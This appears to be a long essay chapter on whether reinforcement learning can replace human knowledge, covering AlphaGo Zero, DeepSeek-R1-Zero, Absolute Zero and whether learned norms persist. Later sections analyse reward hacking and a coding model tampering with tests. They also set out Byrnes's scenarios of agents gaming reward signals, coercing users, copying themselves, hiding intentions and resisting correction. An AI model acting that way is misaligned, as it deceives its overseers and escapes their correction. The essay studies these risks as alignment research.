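AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search through possible moves. The network that proposed moves first learned to predict what human experts would play, then improved through reinforcement learning. The other network estimated who would win from a given position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a larger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

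In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, October 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues stopped training on human games. They gave a single network random weights, so it began by playing random moves. Before each move, a search ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then shifted the network's guess towards the search's choice, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

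After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. Silver's team then played two formal matches:

| Opponent | What the opponent took from people | AlphaGo Zero's training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Expert games, hand-made features | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Expert games, hand-made features | 40 days, 29 million games, larger network | 89–11 |

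The famous 100–0 score doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In a separate test, the new network design alone added about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games.

A fairer comparison used the same network design for both players. Silver's team trained a second network to predict expert moves from an online Go server, and it chose the human move in 60.4 percent of test positions. This network played better at first, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours, even though the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

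But that second network only imitated, whereas language models now usually imitate first and are then trained with reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Master is the closer parallel. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero in 89 of 100 games. Because Master also used hand-made features, we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from starting with human games. Still, a program that starts from human games can become far better than any person and remain weaker than one that starts without them.

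AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. During training it found five common joseki, which are standard corner sequences, and for a time it played some of them often. It later preferred variations that nobody had known. It mastered ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, only late in training, although human beginners learn them early.

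AlphaGo Zero still had some built-in knowledge: the exact rules, a scoring method that worked even for positions that looked unfinished, a network shaped to fit the 19 by 19 board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the game. Two months later DeepMind generalised the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The resulting program, AlphaZero, started from random play with only the rules and reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. The computer scientist Satinder Singh, quoted in Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017), took AlphaGo Zero as a sign that reinforcement learning can do much better than reliance on human expertise.

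Researchers have taken the same step in at least one video game, Minecraft. OpenAI's 2022 program began by imitating videos of people playing, while DreamerV3, a later program from DeepMind researchers, learned to collect diamonds without any human examples.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the language model most often compared with AlphaGo Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without any example solutions. DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

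The model attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic. It earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The reward did not depend on how it reasoned. At each of 10,400 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. This is slightly more than the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

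On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the model gave the most common of several answers. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent, the figure in the first version of DeepSeek's paper.) The model also wrote longer solutions and checked its work more often. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but surged after step 8,000, around the time DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a solution.

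R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, but the model still relied on human work much more than AlphaGo Zero did. Its base model had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek acknowledges that these included many worked solutions in mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. The company says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then pick out and strengthen the good ones. People had also written the problems used in reinforcement learning.

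DeepSeek also trained a more polished model, R1, which first imitated several thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. The two models make a rough test of whether imitation does harm:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the examples and a first round of reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
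| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions about format | 46.6 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

The olympiad and science scores look like a small version of AlphaGo Zero's victory, since the model without human-style examples did better. But R1-Zero trained for about 198 hours and R1 for about 80, on the same number of chips, so the extra reinforcement learning might explain the difference. In the last row, the model without those examples did worse, so a model that learns only to get answers right can remain poor at doing what people ask.

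R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of a solution. DeepSeek thinks the cause may be the pretraining text, most of which was in those two languages. For R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. It tested this reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, that model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the language stayed consistent, results in mathematics were about the same, and results in programming were slightly worse. The effect on a model as large as R1-Zero could be different.

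The mixed languages may be partly the result of drift, since a habit can change without improving when the reward neither encourages nor discourages it. AlphaGo Zero abandoned some of the corner sequences humans play because it had found better ones, but a similar discovery is unlikely to be the whole explanation here, because restoring a single language reduced performance only slightly.

### Problems that the model sets itself

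R1-Zero still needed a supply of problems from people. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, removed that as well by having one model both set problems and solve them. All the problems are about short Python programs. Suppose the model writes a program that subtracts the smallest number in a list from the largest, and chooses the list 3, 9, 4. A computer runs the program and gets 6. This yields three kinds of exercise:

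- predict the output, 6, from the program and the list;
- find a list that makes the program return 6;
- write the program, given some lists, their results and a short description.

The system runs Python to determine whether each answer is right. Before accepting a problem, it also checks that the program runs, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same result twice. The only example Zhao's team supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the model could have started without it.

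The model also receives a reward for setting useful problems. The reward is zero if its own attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, and otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate. A problem solved in one of four attempts therefore earns 0.75, and one solved in three of four earns 0.25. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderately difficult problems, but the reward is highest for the hardest problems that the model can sometimes solve. The effect is similar to self-play in Go, where the opponent improves along with the player.

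The results below are for models with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The scores are averages over several tests.

| Model | Problems from people | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder, before this training | – | 56.6 | 23.9 |
| The same model after Absolute Zero training | none | 61.6 | 39.1 |
| CodeR1 | 12,000 in programming | 61.3 | 33.5 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 in mathematics | 55.6 | 41.6 |
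| PRIME-Zero | 484,000 in mathematics and programming | 37.2 | 45.8 |

Absolute Zero gained 15.2 points in mathematics after practising only on Python programs, while models trained on programming problems written by people gained an average of only 0.65 points. It also did slightly better in programming than the best model trained on human problems. In mathematics, however, the best results came from models that practised on human mathematics problems. The comparison isn't exact, because the models started from different versions of Qwen2.5.

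Larger models gained more, averaging 5.7 points across both subjects with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. A defender of the bitter lesson would expect this from a general method. But larger models also learn more in pretraining, so the result could equally mean that the method depends on starting with a capable model. Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, started with a much lower mathematics score and gained only 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from training on human problems.

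Every model in Absolute Zero had first learned from human text, so the "zero" refers to post-training. Lee and colleagues tried cellular automata in 2026 and still needed human text.

Learning without human data is much harder in language than in Go. A Go game between two random players still has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had a result to learn from after its first game. An untrained language model has almost no chance of earning a first reward. Letting it set its own problems doesn't help, because random tokens almost never form a working program.

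### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Even if human text has to come first, it might matter less as reinforcement learning continues. That depends on whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use the base model's abilities more reliably. Researchers have tried to find out with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

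1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30 percent of attempts and a hard one in 1 percent. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one in 90 percent of attempts and never solves the hard one. Its average score for a single attempt, the usual measure, has risen from 15.5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the hard one, for an average of about 96 percent. The trained model can't get above 50 percent with any number of attempts, because it can no longer solve the hard problem.

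Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment they trained a Qwen2.5 model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Practised problems, 1 attempt | Practised problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
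|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue's team also found that the base model could solve 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, while the trained model could solve 19, all of them among those 23. The base model also gave a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it could have written them itself, though this check covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model's abilities limit what current reinforcement learning can achieve.

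Lucky guesses complicate the AIME result. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue's team gave the models 1,024 attempts on each problem, and someone guessing at random that many times would get about 64 percent of the problems right, or 19 of the 30. Because guessing could inflate the scores, the team removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, then read the solutions to the hardest of those that remained. The base model had answered seven of these, and five of the six solutions that the team could judge clearly included sound reasoning.

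That is reassuring, but the sample is very small. The programming tests are better evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Across about 50 programming problems, the model lost more solutions through training than it gained. The untrained model solved four problems that the trained one missed, and the trained one solved one that the untrained one missed.

The table also suggests that part of the loss may have a less general cause, too little variety in the 2,000 practised problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the single-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on those problems but by only 3.2 on new ones, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. In the same experiments, some other training algorithms left the 256-attempt score slightly above the base model's.

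In *ProRL*, a May 2025 paper, Nvidia researchers tested longer and more varied training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. In parts of mathematics, where it was already strong, training produced the same narrowing that Yue's team had described. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities, but it doesn't show that this works from a plain base model, because the starting model had already learned from R1's solutions.

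In another reply, in June 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues proposed counting an attempt as successful only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. They found that the trained model then kept its lead even with many attempts, because some of the base model's right answers came from faulty reasoning. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces errors of its own. The dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that training on a curriculum, a planned progression of problems, can take a model beyond its base.

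Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues admit that with an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct solution. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's first network gave every legal move some chance, so in principle it could have played any game that the final version played. Yet nobody concludes that three days of self-play merely selected moves that were already there. A model gains an ability, in any useful sense, when it can reliably do something that would earlier have taken an impractical number of attempts. Measured at 256 or 1,024 attempts, Yue's trained models mostly hadn't gained abilities in this sense, though the model in *ProRL* sometimes had.

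Yue's team give a plausible reason for the difference from Go. There are far more possible texts than possible moves, so a language model has to rely on its pretraining to produce anything worth rewarding. Attempts that depart from familiar patterns usually fail, and training then makes them even less likely, so the model stays close to what it learned in pretraining.

AlphaGo Zero learned with the help of search, which R1-Zero lacked. Its final network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, so at every move the network could learn from a far stronger player than itself. Training with verifiable rewards usually gives a language model only its own attempts and a reward for each. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions could outperform its base model, however many attempts both were allowed. In this experiment, imitation added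 more than reinforcement learning did, the reverse of the result in Go. But the stronger model, R1, had itself gained much of its skill from reinforcement learning.

Even if Yue's conclusion is right, reinforcement learning has plenty of room to improve a model. The base model in the table solved 69.1 percent of new problems given 256 attempts, while the best of six training algorithms produced a model that solved 28.1 percent in one attempt after the same early stage of training. Closing that gap would be very useful even if the model gained no new abilities, but pretraining would still limit which problems it could solve.

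### New mathematics

A proof of a previously unproved result is a different kind of evidence, because the model can't have read the solution. One example is problem 728 in a collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős, about when one product of factorials divides another. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro found an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The mathematician Terence Tao considered this a more or less autonomous solution, after some human feedback on a first attempt. But people also found similar results with similar proofs in the literature.

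A Lean proof can be trusted regardless of who produced it, so this result is independently verified in a way that a company's own benchmark score isn't. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Someone still has to confirm that the statement matches the original question, and in this case mathematicians had to work out what Erdős had intended. With an ordinary manuscript, experts also have to check the proof, and until they do, readers have only the word of whoever announced it. Larger claims by AI companies need the same checks.

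A program that begins by imitating people can go beyond them. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol had started from human games, yet in the second game it played a move that astonished professionals and that it estimated a person would choose about once in 10,000 times. A verified new theorem from a language model shows the same thing. It is good evidence against Sutton's premise that imitation provides nothing for later learning to build on. But it is little evidence on whether a model could do without human text, because every model that has produced such a proof began with human text.

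A new proof also doesn't settle the argument over pass@k, because a model might find it by combining known methods in a way that the base model could also have found with enough attempts. To find out, researchers would have to give both models the same problem and the same amount of computation, and count how often each succeeds.

### A cheap and exact measure of success

Self-play worked in Go because a computer can score a finished game exactly and with very little computation. The program could play millions of games, and every gain in its score was a real gain in playing strength. More computation may improve the wrong thing if the score is inexact, and there may be too few attempts to learn from if scoring is slow or expensive.

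The time needed to check answers already limited R1's training. Checking a change to a large program takes much longer than checking the answer to a sum, so DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 solved 49.2 percent of the tasks in one software engineering test, compared with 42.0 percent for DeepSeek's earlier model. Cheaper computation should ease this difficulty, as the bitter lesson implies.

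Inexact measures of success are harder to fix with computation. For general questions, DeepSeek used a second network that predicted which answers people would prefer. As training against this network continued, its scores kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming, an example of reward hacking. Because longer training did damage here, whereas in Go it had produced a stronger player, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task without a dependable reward, and describes pure reinforcement learning on such tasks as an open problem.

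Scientific ideas have the same difficulty, even though scientists eventually test them. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 researchers in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers rated hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the researchers' own papers. Common automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with these experts. Language models acting as judges gave most hypotheses similar, fairly high ratings and strongly favoured those written by language models. A model trained to score well with such a judge would learn to produce ideas that other models rate as new.

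Bao's team got better results from a reward model trained on the experts' preferences. It outperformed leading models by up to 27 percent and matched the experts' ratings more closely than the experts matched one another. This may be good enough to train on, but it makes human judgement the measure of success again, and the scientists in the study preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones. AlphaGo Zero could abandon a familiar corner sequence because its score depended only on who won. Rewarding a model for matching these scientists' preferences would favour familiar ideas.

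Some uses of language can be judged only by their effect on people. An explanation succeeds only if its reader understands it, whereas a proof can be valid even if nobody does. A Go program could get better at the game while getting worse at predicting human moves, but a model has to predict people to explain, advise or negotiate well. It could learn to do this from conversations instead of text, as Sutton would prefer, but each conversation takes up a person's time, which computation can't supply.

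## Whether the lesson applies to norms as well as knowledge

The text that teaches a model chemistry also shows it how people think they ought to behave. Writers condemn liars, admit mistakes, credit other people's ideas and try to make themselves understood. If reinforcement learning can replace human ways of playing Go, perhaps it will replace these norms too. The inference runs as follows:

1. General methods discard human knowledge as they scale.
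2. The norms a model absorbs from text are human knowledge.
3. So general methods will discard those norms as they scale.

An equally simple argument leads to the opposite conclusion:

1. General methods learn better as they scale.
2. Language models learned human norms by a general method.
3. So language models will learn those norms better as they scale.

The pessimistic argument needs the wide reading of the bitter lesson, which covers knowledge learned from data, while the optimistic argument suits the narrow reading. But both arguments treat a norm as if it were a chemical fact or a good move in Go, which is a problem under either reading.

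### Who argues each way

Silver and Sutton come close to the pessimistic argument when they discuss reasoning. Language models reason in human language, but they think it "highly unlikely" that this is the best medium for computation, and they expect systems that learn from experience to find more efficient ones. Such a system would no longer follow the human norm of legible communication, for the same reason that AlphaGo Zero stopped playing some standard corner sequences. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that this could make future systems harder to interpret.

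The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, extends the worry to honesty and kindness. He thinks today's language models usually behave decently because they learn their habits from human writing. Reinforcement learning for performance doesn't teach those habits, and as developers use more of it, he sees a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour. He argues from how the training works, not from the bitter lesson, so his conclusion could hold even if the pessimistic argument fails.

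Roger Dearnaley, who also writes about AI safety, uses the lesson more hopefully in *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI*. He argues that language models understand human values in proportion to the size of their training sets, so developers should teach values through simple methods and a lot of data instead of correcting a model after pretraining. In his proposed training text, every AI character acts for the good of humanity. Human characters can still lie and steal, because the model has to understand real people. Tags distinguish them from the AI characters, and an AI narrator comments on their bad conduct.

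It's doubtful whether Dearnaley's proposal follows the bitter lesson. Dearnaley expects AI to write most of the training data, but someone still has to decide what a perfectly moral AI would say. That puts the designers' own moral views into the system through the data, much as Rogers says developers put in their knowledge of benchmarks.

Scott Viteri argues in *Nature < Nurture for AIs* that training data shapes an AI's values more than its hardware or learning algorithm does, and he compares alignment researchers to parents. He also suggests why good values might come with greater ability. To invent language models, octopuses would need chip factories and worldwide supply chains, and so a way to cooperate in enormous groups. Viteri expects octopuses that managed this to have reasonably human values. But he admits that a civilisation devoted to making paperclips might also coordinate very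 well, and he expects AI to become dangerous before any pressure towards cooperation has made it wise.

The optimistic argument has a more basic weakness. As Dearnaley points out, a model trained on human text also learns about deception and power-seeking. Scale should make it better at predicting both honest people and frauds.

### Means and ends

The corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero gave up and the ones it preferred were means to the same end, and the score showed which were better. A norm usually limits the means or helps to set the end. The rule against bribing an opponent isn't a theory about how to win at Go, so evidence that bribery works wouldn't count against the rule.

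Norms can still be mistaken. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel uses the distinction between facts and values to argue that AI can't become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people may choose wrongly. Someone has to decide whose conduct the AI should learn from, and whether to leave out sociopaths or fundamentalists. This also counts against the optimistic argument, because a more accurate copy of what people do isn't necessarily a better standard of conduct.

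Moral mistakes differ from factual ones in how people find them. Experiments can correct errors in physics and refute slave owners' false beliefs about the people they enslaved, but they can't show that profit is no excuse for slavery, which takes moral argument.

Some norms depend partly on beliefs about what works. Doctors once thought they had a duty to bleed feverish patients. Evidence that bleeding did harm ended the practice, but not the duty to help the patient. Legibility is similar. Writing out each step helps a reasoner catch errors, and a better way of catching them would make it unnecessary for that purpose, but other people would still need the steps to check the work. The bitter lesson can therefore apply to the part of a norm that is a means to an end, but not to the rest.

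*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (2021) argues that technical elements unrelated to reward might best support certain moral demands. For example, a developer could stop an agent from making payments without approval, however much reward a payment would bring. This built-in limit may well lower the agent's score, but it is meant to do so in some situations. A low score therefore doesn't show that the limit has failed, the way it would for one of Deep Blue's chess features.

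### Norms that help, make no difference or cost reward

Even if a score can't show that a norm is mistaken, training on the score can still remove it. Suppose a model follows a norm with probability p. It earns an average reward of F when it follows the norm and B when it breaks it. Its expected reward is

J = pF + (1 − p)B,

which changes with p at the rate F − B. If F is larger, reinforcement learning makes the model follow the norm more often. If B is larger, the model breaks it more often. If they are equal, training exerts no consistent pressure either way. The origin of the norm doesn't appear in the formula, so a norm learned from human text has no special protection and no special disadvantage.

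Legibility is a norm that can improve performance. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of maths problems when it explains each step clearly and 40 percent when it doesn't. F − B is then 0.2, and training strengthens the habit. But training keeps clear explanation only while it works best, as it would a Go opening. If a larger model discovers a private shorthand that solves 70 percent, the difference becomes −0.1 and training favours the shorthand. The bitter lesson implies that this becomes more likely as computation grows, and Silver and Sutton expect it to happen to reasoning in human language.

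Other norms make no difference to the reward. Suppose a coding model sometimes adds a comment crediting the author of code it has borrowed. Comments don't affect the tests, so the bitter lesson gives no reason to expect the habit to grow or fade, but it can still change by chance. Say four of eight attempts include the credit, and one of those four passes, along with three of the others. The average reward is 0.5, so each pass has a weight of +0.5 and each failure −0.5. The weights add up to −1 for the credited programs and +1 for the rest. Training therefore makes the credit slightly rarer, although the credit had no effect on the results, and the next group of attempts might make it more common. R1-Zero's mixing of English and Chinese may be partly this kind of drift. Since following such a norm doesn't lower the reward, even a small added reward for following it should bring it back.

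In the remaining case, following the norm lowers the reward. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 if its program passes the tests, and it can either write a working program or alter the tests so that any program passes. If honest work succeeds 30 percent of the time and tampering always succeeds, F − B is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, which puts strong pressure on the model to cheat.

However, training can't reinforce cheating until the model tries it. If pretraining has left the model so honest that it tampers only once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 0.16 percent chance of including any tampering. But in 5.3 million attempts, the number R1-Zero made, it would tamper about 530 times even if that rate stayed the same, and each success makes the next more likely. Initial honesty might therefore prevent cheating in a short training run but not in a long one. The bitter lesson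 predicts the same for any initial bias against an option that earns reward.

But the comparison with Go fails because a higher score doesn't mean the same thing in both cases. AlphaGo Zero's new sequences made it a better player, whereas the tampering model delivers software that doesn't work. The developers can also reverse the pressure by securing the tests, so that tampering earns no reward and honest work, at 30 percent, is the better strategy. How well this norm holds up with more computation depends on how well people have written the reward, which the bitter lesson doesn't cover.

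### Four senses of persistence

If the coding model does start tampering, it isn't obvious that training has destroyed its honesty. A norm can persist, or fail to persist, in four senses:

| What persists | How researchers can test it | What they might find in the coding model |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Observe the model on the kind of task it trained on | It tampers with tests |
| The representation of the norm | Question the model or examine its internal activity | It still classes tampering as dishonest |
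| The ability to restore the behaviour cheaply | Compare the retraining it needs with what a model that never learned the norm needs | A few hundred examples make it honest again |
| The extension to new situations | Observe the model on tasks unlike its training | It gives honest medical advice but falsifies expense claims |

A norm that training has weakened but not erased may still be easy to restore. Dearnaley cites a proof that a suitable prompt can make any behaviour likely if the model learned it in pretraining and can still produce it. He is worried about bad behaviour that developers have tried to suppress, but the same reasoning should apply to honesty that reinforcement learning has suppressed. This would offer little protection if nobody knew the model needed the prompt.

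A model can also keep a behaviour on familiar tasks without extending it to new ones. It may report its results honestly where an automatic check would catch a lie but not elsewhere, and researchers who test only the checked tasks would conclude that it was still honest.

The representation of a norm is the easiest of the four to overrate, because a system can know a norm without being motivated by it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020) introduced ETHICS, which tests whether a model can predict people's moral judgements in written scenarios about matters such as justice, duty and virtue. A competent con artist could do well on this test, since knowing what people expect makes it easier to deceive them. Dearnaley likewise writes that a system has to care about human values as well as know them.

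Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that the norms and social conventions in human text constrain what today's language models produce, as well as adding to what they know. It contrasts these models with the paperclip maximiser, an older thought experiment about a machine that might understand human values perfectly and still be indifferent to them.

Byrnes explains how pretraining could have this effect. A network that learns that "a" comes next in some context will output "a" there. Similarly, a network that learns to predict a writer's apology can produce an apology without any desire to apologise. In a base model, knowing a norm therefore brings some tendency to act on it. The tendency depends on the context, because the network can also continue a swindler's letter in the swindler's style. A reinforcement learning agent that observes what people do does not automatically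 do the same.

### An agent that learns only from experience

That missing step matters most for an agent that never trains on human text. According to Physics World, David Silver said at a 2025 forum in Heidelberg that giving AI existing human knowledge doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself. Sutton said in his MIT lecture that the core of such a system might take only about five pages of code, The Tech reports.

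An agent like this never learned norms from text that it could lose. Its conduct depends on its reward, and Sutton told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary. The reward could be for winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. For animals in general he suggested pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and he would add a reward for understanding the environment better. None of these examples involves honesty or other people's welfare.

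Byrnes illustrates the result with a man, Ahmed, who stands in a queue, gets ice cream after a few minutes and annoys nobody. An agent watching him learns what he wants and how to get ice cream. It learns nothing about whether it ought to queue, and will queue only if it wants ice cream and queueing is a good way to get it. An agent can learn to follow many norms this way, because breaking them often has bad consequences. But Byrnes argues that if following norms serves the agent's interests in 95 percent of situations, the agent still has no reason to follow them in the other 5 percent.

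Most people would queue even when they could get away with pushing in. Byrnes attributes this to the brain's reward system, which makes fitting in and caring about others rewarding in themselves. He thinks developers might one day give an AI a similar reward, but nobody yet knows how the brain's version works. The bitter lesson doesn't rule out his approach, because it concerns how an agent earns its reward, and someone has to choose that reward for any agent that learns from experience.

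### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton don't propose to give an agent one fixed reward. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", they suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the environment. If the user asks for help with Spanish, the reward could be exam results. For fitness, it could be a combination such as

r = w₁ × sleep + w₂ × steps − w₃ × resting heart rate,

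where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ say how much each signal counts. A user who complains of exhaustion would cause the system to reduce w₂. The agent would learn from its measurements all day, and occasional complaints would correct what it was aiming at, so that a little human data could guide a great deal of learning.

They think this could make AI safer. If an agent made so many paperclips that people became alarmed, the system could change the agent's reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set one another when somebody games them. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

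Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably learn from experience, but he thinks their plan for controlling it would fail. A capable agent could increase any of the signals that make up its reward in ways the user would hate. It could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to report satisfaction. Changing how much each signal counts only helps if some combination is safe, and Byrnes thinks none is.

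Byrnes also doubts that corrections would come in time. If an agent plans to copy itself to another computer or rewrite its own reward, changing the reward afterwards is too late. The agent's goals may also differ from its reward, because it chooses between plans using a learned estimate of how good they are, and that estimate can be wrong in unfamiliar situations. He compares this to people who avoid an addictive drug even though their brains would reward them for taking it, and to addicts who take medicine that blocks the reward. To whoever designed the reward, an AI that did the same would be resisting correction.

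Byrnes accepts that trial and error works for now. Developers see a system misbehave, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and hide its intentions. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published in June 2025, he adds that developers have to write such rewards in code rather than natural language. Silver and Sutton's network would learn part of the reward from users, but Byrnes thinks the agent would still cheat, just in a different way.

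One reader replied that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents. That is plausible for cheating that spoils the product, such as code that doesn't run, but much less reassuring for cheating that users can't detect.

Byrnes argues convincingly against the idea that feedback can keep correcting an agent however capable it becomes. Silver doesn't claim that it can, and in a podcast that Byrnes quotes, he said he didn't claim to have the answers and that an enormous amount of research remained. Byrnes's near certainty that such an agent would be indifferent to people is harder to accept. It depends on the claim that every reward developers might try would favour harming people once the agent was powerful enough, which he supports with examples rather than a proof.

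His conclusion also applies most clearly to agents that learn from scratch, but Silver and Sutton's main example, AlphaProof, began with human proofs. An agent built on a language model would start with norms from human text, and following those norms could raise, lower or not affect its later rewards.

### Sutton on passing on values

Sutton himself discusses the values of future AI in terms of upbringing. Patel suggested that parents should give their children robust values rather than plan their careers, and that developers could likewise aim for AI that is honest and refuses harmful requests. Sutton asked whether there were any values everyone could agree on. Patel thought not, but said this didn't stop parents from giving their children a good education. Sutton seemed to accept that, and added that people should try to make change voluntary instead of imposing it. He expected children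 to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

In an interview with IBM, he said that children internalise kindness, fairness and cooperation when adults show them, and that AI can learn the same way. He warned that people who treat AI as an enemy risk giving it every reason to resist them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that alignment doesn't have to be flawless and should resemble the ways people reconcile their differences. He would regard some AI systems, though not self-driving cars, more as citizens than as tools.

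Sutton expects norms to change because new generations have always revised the values they received, not because computation will prove the old norms inferior. He would not necessarily consider an AI that dropped some of our norms a failure, but Byrnes thinks it matters enormously which ones it dropped.

The comparison with children seems to conflict with Sutton's view of learning. He denies that imitation is a basic way of learning, so it is unclear how seeing kindness would make a child kind. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) can explain this more easily because it draws on Aristotle to propose that AI could acquire good values by copying morally admirable people. Sutton could say that a child tries being kind and experiences the results, but that would teach the child when kindness is rewarded, which is all the agent watching Ahmed could learn.

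Even imitation depends on what the learner already cares about. Byrnes observes that people are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does. He also mentions psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths empathy and instead made them better at faking it. Most children learn from good examples because they already want to be like the people around them. An agent that learned only from experience would want that only if its reward gave it a reason to.

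## How much of the pretrained model survives reinforcement learning

Norms that don't affect a model's reward can still change by accident during training. The risk depends on how much reinforcement learning changes the model.

### Bits per attempt

One way to estimate the change is to ask how much information the rewards contain. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event to which a model gave probability p carries −log₂ p bits. When the network in the earlier example gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25 and "Paris" came next, the text supplied 2 bits. If a model passes a test with probability p, the result of an attempt supplies on average

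H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10 percent it is 0.47, and at 1 percent only 0.08. Patel, in a post about *bits per sample*, notes that for most of training each result carries little information.

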